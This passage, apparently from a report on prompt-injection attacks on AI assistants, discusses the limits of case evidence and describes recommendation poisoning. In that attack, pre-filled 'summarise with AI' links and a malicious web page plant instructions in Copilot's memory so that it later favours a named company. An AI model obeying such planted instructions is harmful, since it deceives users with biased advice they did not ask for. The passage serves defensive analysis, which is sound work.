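A demonstration shows only that at least one attack succeeded. One successful email would produce the same kind of case report whether it was the only success in ten attempts or in ten million. The failed attempts may be the best evidence that a detector works, but researchers who report a flaw normally can't see the vendor's records of blocked attacks.

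The cases can't be used to compare the channels either. Varonis found all three link attacks, while Måløy found the ones in Word and Outlook. If Varonis had studied emails and Måløy links, the counts might have been reversed. None of the five attacks in the table involves a user trying to cheat the company running the assistant, perhaps because researchers and vendors treat such attempts differently from flaws that expose other people's data. A customer who talks the help desk into an undeserved refund harms the company, but the company may record the refund as a mistaken payment.

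Comparing attacks in user messages with attacks in retrieved documents would require a vendor's records of how many of each it screened, how many it blocked, and how many of those blocked were attacks. To estimate how many attacks it missed, the vendor would also have to examine a random sample of what it let through. If attacks are very rare, the sample would need to be large. For example, if one in 10,000 documents let through contains an attack, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

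### Companies that plant recommendations

Real attempts are better documented for a less dramatic attack. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a study of web links designed to plant recommendations in an assistant's memory. Some websites have a button for summarising the page with AI. The button opens an assistant with a message already filled in, as in Reprompt, and the message can include an instruction to remember a certain company as the best in its field.

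The company named in such an instruction wants the assistant to favour it in later conversations, after the user has forgotten clicking the button. In Microsoft's example, a finance director clicks one of these buttons on a blog post, and weeks later the assistant recommends a fictional cloud provider, Relecloud, for a large investment. The instruction arrives in the user channel and, once saved, returns in later conversations as the assistant's own memory.

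Microsoft looked for these instructions in patterns on the public web and in signals from Defender, its security software. It found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Unlike the Copilot demonstrations, these were real attempts to influence people's assistants. The count doesn't measure how many people clicked each link, and it can't be converted into a rate for the whole web without knowing how many pages and links the search covered.

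The count also doesn't show whether the prompts changed what assistants recommended. For a prompt to do so, someone has to click the link, and the assistant then has to save the text, recall it and change its advice, much as in the memory injection attacks described earlier. An experiment could measure the last three steps by opening each link in a fresh account, checking what the assistant saved, and later asking it for a recommendation. It would also need an identical account without the link for comparison, because the assistant might recommend a well-known company anyway.

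One of Måløy's earlier findings shows that an assistant can save such text. According to iTnews, he disclosed in June 2026 that a malicious web page could make Copilot store an unwanted memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The memory persisted across the user's web and work sessions until the user deleted it. A check limited to links would have missed the planted text because it was in the page Copilot read, not in a message filled in by a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw for all its business customers, with no action needed on their part.
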